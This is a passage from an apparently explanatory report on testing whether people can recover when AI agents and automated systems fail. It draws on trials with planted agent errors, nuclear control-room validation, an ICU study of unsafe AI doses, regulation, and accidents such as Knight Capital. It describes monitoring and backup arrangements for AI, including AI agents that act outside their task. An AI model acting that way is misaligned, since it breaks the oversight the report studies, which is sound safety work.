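4. The failure happens without warning. The testers use a recorded version of the agent's output, so that everyone faces the same mistake.
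5. The testers record what people do until they reach the safe state or time runs out.
6. Afterwards they explain the deception and ask participants not to tell colleagues who haven't taken part yet.

The unassisted group needs to face the same difficulty, in this case prices that change every hour. If a third of that group also publishes old prices, the task itself is hard and the agent isn't the only problem. The trial in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in AI advice had no such group.

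| Measure | How to define it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the failure to the first question or action about it | Counting a glance at the right part of the screen |
| Correct diagnosis | The person names the cause without prompting | Asking "Is anything wrong?", which gives it away |
| Time to a safe state | Until prices are correct and other programs are unaffected | Averaging only the people who succeeded |
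| Damage | Wrong orders, and good work that someone undid | Ignoring takeovers when the agent was right |

A test that measures only attention can miss people who will fail to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

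Average recovery times can be similarly misleading because they leave out people who never recover. If six of ten programmers fix the prices in eight minutes and the other four never do, the average is still eight minutes. The main result should be the share of people who reached the safe state before the deadline, which here is 60%.

Half an hour is also a short time to get used to an assistant. Someone who has relied on an agent for a year may check it much less than a volunteer who first used it that morning, so short trials probably make recovery look easier than it is. Recruiting existing users and having them work on a copy of their own project would reduce this problem. A completely new product has no existing users, so the results of its first trial should be treated as optimistic.

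### Each person can be surprised only once

People often miss an assistant's first failure and are better at catching later ones, because they have learned that it can fail. In the air traffic experiment described earlier, the assistant missed six conflicts per student, so most of the data came from students who had already had a chance to see it fail. That is a reasonable way to study an unreliable assistant, but when an assistant fails only once in several years, nearly every failure will happen to someone who has never seen it fail before.

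A trial of surprise therefore gets one result from each participant, and this makes strong claims expensive. If the true share of people who fail to recover is *p*, the chance that all *n* participants recover is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving gives roughly

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

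| Participants, all of whom recovered | True failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all 30 people in a test recover, one user in ten could still fail to. To claim a failure rate below 1%, a developer needs to test about 300 people without a single failure, or about 475 if one person fails. Testing 30 people ten times each doesn't help, because only the first test surprises them. If people work in crews, each crew counts as one person.

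Comparing two designs also takes a lot of people. If a new display cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Response times carry more information than pass-or-fail results. With about 64 people in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in average response time.

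The statistical model that Mole and colleagues built from drivers' responses to silent steering failures predicts the whole spread of response times, including the slow ones. A tester could use such a model to estimate how many people would miss a deadline that few participants missed. But the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the spread being right, and that is hardest to be sure of for the slowest few people.

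Testing can also continue after the assistant is in use. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners spot them. This produces far more data than any laboratory could, but the screeners know that fake weapons will appear, so the results show how well people watch when they expect to be tested.

### How nuclear regulators test a control room

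Nuclear plants have the most developed version of such a test, called integrated system validation. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) set out a method and review criteria for the NRC. Validation is now part of the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, which its staff use to review new and modernised control rooms.

The plant's designer builds the control room in a full simulator, with the displays, procedures and staffing that the real plant will have. Crews of operators, who shouldn't have worked on the design, then run through a range of scenarios, including normal operation, accidents, failures of the automation and the loss of displays or alarms. The testers set the pass criteria beforehand. They measure what happens to the plant, what the crew does, how well the operators understand the situation and how heavy their workload is. If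 a crew fails one of the criteria, the designer must find and resolve the cause before the regulator accepts the design.

A full validation tests all of recovery together. A crew may have a good alarm and a good procedure but find that the procedure requires a display that the same failure has switched off. Separate tests of the alarm and the procedure would miss that. But a full validation comes late, when changes are expensive, so designers are better off also testing parts of the control room with operators much earlier.

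The weak point of these tests is the small number of crews. The procedure-automation study described earlier had eight. Even if all eight crews recover from a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Running more scenarios with the same crews can expose more design problems, but it doesn't make the sample of crews larger. The crews also know that they are in a test and that something will go wrong. A successful validation is therefore good evidence that trained people can recover using this control room, but much weaker evidence of how often they will.

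Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that much of the NRC's human-factors guidance rests on research from aviation and defence or on operating experience, with few nuclear experiments. Experiments with real crews are difficult because operators can reach a good outcome in many ways. In some of its studies, the NRC had a member of the research team play the senior operator, which made the runs easier to compare but less like real crew work.

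### Tests of clinical tools and coding agents

The closest clinical equivalent took place in a simulated intensive-care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, and a researcher played the nurse. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change the doses. The physician also had to decide whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

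The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were dangerous, with extreme doses. The first was always safe.

| Physicians' response | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 29% | 83% |
| Stopped it or asked for a senior opinion | Not reported | 92% |

The 83% means that physicians would have let about 13 of 76 dangerous recommendations go ahead. The 92% is harder to interpret because physicians wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any AI advice, so some requests probably had nothing to do with spotting an error. Physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which is a drawback, although some of these refusals may have been reasonable because there is no single correct dose in sepsis.

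The nurse then tried to talk each physician into accepting one of the unsafe recommendations. Two junior physicians who had stopped it changed their minds. Few tests of AI advice include a colleague, although someone else is usually at the bedside on a real ward.

Festor and colleagues tested only one part of a takeover, whether physicians would reject bad advice. The physicians did not have to rescue a patient after a wrong dose. They faced no time pressure, and the question about stopping the AI prompted them to look for a reason to stop it. Some had seen only one good recommendation before the first bad one, and they knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients. Most of these conditions, along with the extreme doses, should make errors easier to catch. In a fuller trial, physicians would use a good assistant for weeks and then face one plausible error during a busy simulated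 shift, with the simulated patient deteriorating until someone corrected it.

No published trial of coding agents seems to have done anything comparable. In the handoff benchmark described earlier, AI models took over from other models. In the study by Borg and colleagues, developers took over working code, so they had no failure to recover from. A proper test would resemble the trial of the shop's agent, with separate groups for a crash, a convincing mistake and an action outside the task. Each group would need 300 people to support a claim of 1%.

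A trial in which 300 programmers each spend four hours on one failure takes 1,200 hours, or $120,000 at $100 an hour. A large AI company could easily afford that for its most dangerous failures. A hospital testing intensive-care software would have more trouble finding 300 specialists, and would have to accept a weaker claim.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, and to 2 August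 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither category includes ordinary coding agents.

Article 14 doesn't require a trial in which people override a failing system. Article 9 does require developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to make sure the systems meet the Act's other requirements. A careful developer could read this as a reason to run a takeover trial, but another could decide it is enough to check that the stop button works. The Act doesn't specify which test is required, though technical standards may eventually do so.

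In the United States, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Developers should describe the method, the data behind it and any validation results in plain language, and the output should identify missing or unexpected patient data. The exemption doesn't cover software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review and urgency makes automation bias worse.

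The exclusion is sensible, and it applies the same deadline as any takeover. For all other software, the condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. Developers "may need to perform usability testing" to show that they meet it, but only "in some cases". The intensive-care simulation gives some reason to want more testing than that. The 19 physicians whose gaze the researchers could track looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look at its explanations or go back to the patient's data more often.

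Software that counts as a medical device can face stricter expectations. Under the guidance on automatic treatment described earlier, manufacturers should verify that users can do what a fallback mode requires. FDA's general 2016 guidance on human-factors testing recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. That is enough to find many common design problems, but even if all 15 recover, the true failure rate could still be about 18%.

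The NRC comes closest to asking for proof that people can recover, because its reviewers expect to see crews manage failures in the finished control room. Its review model is guidance, so a designer can propose another way to meet the regulations. Like the EU and FDA rules, the model sets no general limit on how many people may fail to recover.

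## When should recovery not depend on a person?

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, began sending unintended orders. It was supposed to handle 212 small customer orders, but it traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The software kept sending orders while engineers looked for the fault. At one point they made the problem worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

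According to the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the engineers had to diagnose the system while it was making about 90,000 trades a minute.

Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the legal case, suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop orders automatically at a set limit. Knight had a risk-monitoring tool, but it wasn't connected to the order system, so the orders didn't stop when they passed the firm's own limits. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, an automatic limit of $500 million would have stopped the orders in under four minutes, before anyone understood the fault.

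### How much time the process allows

Bainbridge thought the right response depended on whether a process can be stopped and how fast it fails. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If it is safe to spend several minutes working out what is happening, an operator can shut the process down by hand. If the process can't be stopped, as with an aircraft in flight, and stabilising it takes more actions than a practised operator has time for, some of those actions must be automatic.

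Other failures develop in seconds and without warning, as in Bainbridge's example of a pressurised water nuclear reactor. Even an operator who had been running the plant by hand would have no useful knowledge of such a fault, so it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. Bainbridge concluded that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

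*Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from the UK's nuclear regulator (ONR), says that safety systems should keep a plant within its limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start, adjust or disable them. A designer following this guidance couldn't count on the operator of the earlier chemical reactor, even though that operator needed only 16 of the 20 minutes available. The rule leaves room for an operator who is slow, busy or wrong at first.

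### When the assistant is better than the person

Even when people have time to step in, their judgement may not be good enough. Bainbridge asked whose decision should count when a company uses a computer for that reason, and she called checking such a computer an impossible task.

Doctors may soon face that task. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO. *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (International Business Times, 2026) describes it as a team of AI agents acting as virtual physicians. The test used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains how an earlier version of the test worked. The doctor or the AI started with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions, ordered tests and committed to one diagnosis.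 Another AI model with the full case file supplied the answers.

MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the benchmark's complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

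If the system crashed and a generalist took over 100 of the hardest cases, about 36 patients would get the right diagnosis instead of 83. That is far fewer, but still much better than having no doctor.

The outcome is harder to predict if the system keeps running but gives wrong answers. It would be wrong in 17 of the 100 cases, and the published averages don't show how many of those a doctor would get right. If doctors did as well on those cases as they do on average, they would get about six right. If a doctor corrected all six but also replaced 10% of the AI's 83 correct answers with wrong ones, accuracy would fall from 83% to about 81%, and the hospital would have done better without the doctor's corrections.

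#### What the comparison leaves out

The study tested a working assistant, so it provides little evidence about a broken one. In the 2025 version, the model with the case file gave consistent answers and invented plausible results for any medical test that the file didn't include. In a hospital, an AI may receive another patient's scan or results from a mislabelled blood sample. Even if it reasons well from the wrong scan, it will still be wrong, while a doctor at the bedside may notice that the scan doesn't match the patient.

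The doctors also started every case from the beginning, so the scores don't show how well they would take over a half-finished investigation or whether they would notice the AI's most dangerous errors. Nori and colleagues add that none of their patients were healthy, so they couldn't measure how often the AI would find a disease that wasn't there. They also ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists. Microsoft's study included no specialist teams.

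The gap between doctors and AI also varies with the cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another 2026 study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%. Losing the assistant would matter much less in those cases.

Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which real patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. Unless the researchers also make the system fail, they won't learn much about how well people can take over from it.

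A doctor may also be able to recover from an AI failure without matching the AI's diagnostic skill, because making a patient safe can be much easier than diagnosing the illness. A doctor who would never identify a rare disease can still treat low blood pressure, stop a suspect drug and call a specialist. A hospital that relies on doctors as backup should test whether they can do those things in time.

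### Who gets the blame

A company might keep a person in charge even if that person has little chance of preventing harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that such a person can be blamed for a failure they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but here the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let out cooling water. The operators had no direct display of the water level, and the reading they used instead led them to think there was too much water, so they turned off backup pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish argues that this drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and from managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters.

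The accident is also evidence against human takeover, because it would probably have been much less serious if nobody had touched the pumps. The operators had been put in a position where they were likely to fail, but their actions still made the accident worse.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some responsibility. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car for hours that seldom needed help, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

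Two prominent accidents show that naming a responsible person is no evidence that the person can recover from a failure, but they can't establish how often operators get too much of the blame.

### What could take over instead

Automatic shutdown needs only a measurement and a limit, so it can act before anyone has diagnosed the fault. It works well when the system is safe once stopped. At Three Mile Island the reactor shut down within seconds, as designed, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling.

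If a process can't just stop, a simpler independent controller can hold it in a safe state. For the chemical reactor, this might be a device that opens the backup cooling whenever the temperature passes a limit. The device can't finish the batch, but engineers can test nearly everything it does. It needs its own sensor, valve and power supply. ONR compares a safety system to the net under a tightrope walker, because removing the net wouldn't disturb the walk. If removing the backup would disturb normal operation, the backup probably isn't separate enough.

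A second AI can take over work that is too complicated for a simple controller. It can read a long log almost instantly, and in the coding handoffs described earlier, AI successors with a full log solved about half the tasks. The main danger is that the same problem will disable both the main system and its backup, as with the CrowdStrike update. Engineers call this common-cause failure. At Three Mile Island, someone had left valves on the backup water lines shut after a routine test two days earlier, so the backup pumps started but the water couldn't get through. Two AI models might also rely on the same outdated document, or have learned the same mistake in training.

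An invented example shows how much this matters. An assistant makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 cases, and a backup checks its work:

| Backup | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Second AI that misses 5% of errors, for unrelated reasons | 100 |
| The same AI, if 30% of the errors fool both models | 600 + 5% of 1,400 = 670 |
| Person who misses 20% of errors, for unrelated reasons | 400 |

A person who is less accurate than a second AI can still catch more of the assistant's errors, because the person and the assistant make different mistakes. Automation bias weakens this advantage if the person sees the assistant's answer first. A developer can give the assistant and the second AI the same cases and count the errors they share. Using a model from another company may reduce that number, but doesn't guarantee it.

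The remaining option is to withhold the assistant or let it advise without acting. How much people lose as a result depends on what they would have without it. Knight could have traded more slowly and given up some profit. If MAI-DxO did as well in hospitals as it did in the test, withholding it from patients who can see only a generalist would leave many of them with the wrong diagnosis.

### Comparing the costs

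Suppose an automated factory process fails in 100 of 100,000 runs. An operator recovers 80 of the failures and saves the batch each time. The other 20 cause harm. An automatic shutdown would prevent harm in 99 of the failures but lose the batch in all 100. Each harm costs $10,000 and each lost batch costs $500.

Person: 20 × $10,000 = $200,000

Shutdown: 1 × $10,000 + 100 × $500 = $60,000

Shutdown is much cheaper. But if a batch is worth $5,000, shutdown costs $510,000 and relying on a person becomes the better choice. The two options cost the same when a batch is worth $1,900.

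False alarms also count against shutdown. With $500 batches, shutdown has a $140,000 advantage, which mistakenly stopping 280 healthy runs would erase. That is fewer than three in every 1,000 runs, and a factory with an unreliable sensor could easily exceed that rate.

The factory might not have to choose. The operator could try first, and the shutdown could act only if the operator hadn't succeeded by a set time. If it still prevents 99% of the remaining harm, the costs are:

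| Arrangement | Expected harms | Lost batches | Cost with $500 batches | Cost with $5,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 | 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Shutdown alone | 1 | 100 | $60,000 | $510,000 |
| Person first, then shutdown | 0.2 | 20 | $12,000 | $102,000 |

The combination is cheapest at both prices, but it needs enough time for both attempts. If the chemical reactor takes three minutes to shut down safely, the shutdown has to start by minute 17, which leaves just enough time for an operator who needs 16 minutes. The operator also must not be able to disable the shutdown because of one misleading reading, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the pumps.

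These calculations leave out wages and training, and they assign a dollar value to harm. If the harms are serious injuries, few people would accept 19 more of them to save batches worth $5,000 each. The factory should first decide how many injuries it can justify, then compare the costs of the arrangements that stay below that number.

### What people are still good for

An automatic shutdown responds only to faults that its designer thought to measure. Bainbridge noted that written procedures can't cover everything either, so plants rely on operators to fill the gaps. She considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. At Three Mile Island, a recently arrived supervisor stopped the leak by having the crew close another valve in the same line, but it had lasted more than two hours and the core was already in serious trouble.

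This argument was stronger in 1983, when computers could do little in situations nobody had programmed them to handle. Current AI can diagnose diseases that most doctors never see. People still have an advantage when they know something the AI doesn't, such as how the patient looks or what the maintenance crew did yesterday.

People also have to decide which goals the assistant should put first. A patient may prefer a shorter life at home to another operation, and a factory's managers may prefer to lose a batch than to damage a pump they can't replace. Diagnostic skill can't settle these questions, but people can often answer them in advance by recording the patient's wishes or setting the limit at which the factory shuts down.

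Accountability doesn't require a person to take over at the last second. Bainbridge expected people to keep a role partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them. A manager who approves a trading limit has days to think about it and the authority to change it. It is fairer to hold that manager responsible for the limit than to blame an engineer for failing to diagnose the software while it made 90,000 trades a minute.

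### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | Preferable when |
|---|---|
| Person takes over | There is ample time, trials show that people can recover, and the fault may be new or the right outcome depends on what someone wants |
| Automatic shutdown | A sensor can detect the danger, the stopped state is safe, and stopping costs little compared with the harm |
| Simpler independent controller | The process can't stop, but a few fixed actions can keep it safe |
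| Second AI | The task is too fast or too hard for people and too complicated for a simple controller, and tests show that the two models seldom fail together |
| No deployment, or advice only | None of the others works in time, and the harm would be unacceptable |

One system may need several automatic safeguards. An automatic drug pump could stop at a maximum dose, a simple controller could keep a steady rate if a sensor fails, and a second AI could check the treatment plan for errors. The doctor would then have enough time to talk to the patient and decide whether to continue the treatment.
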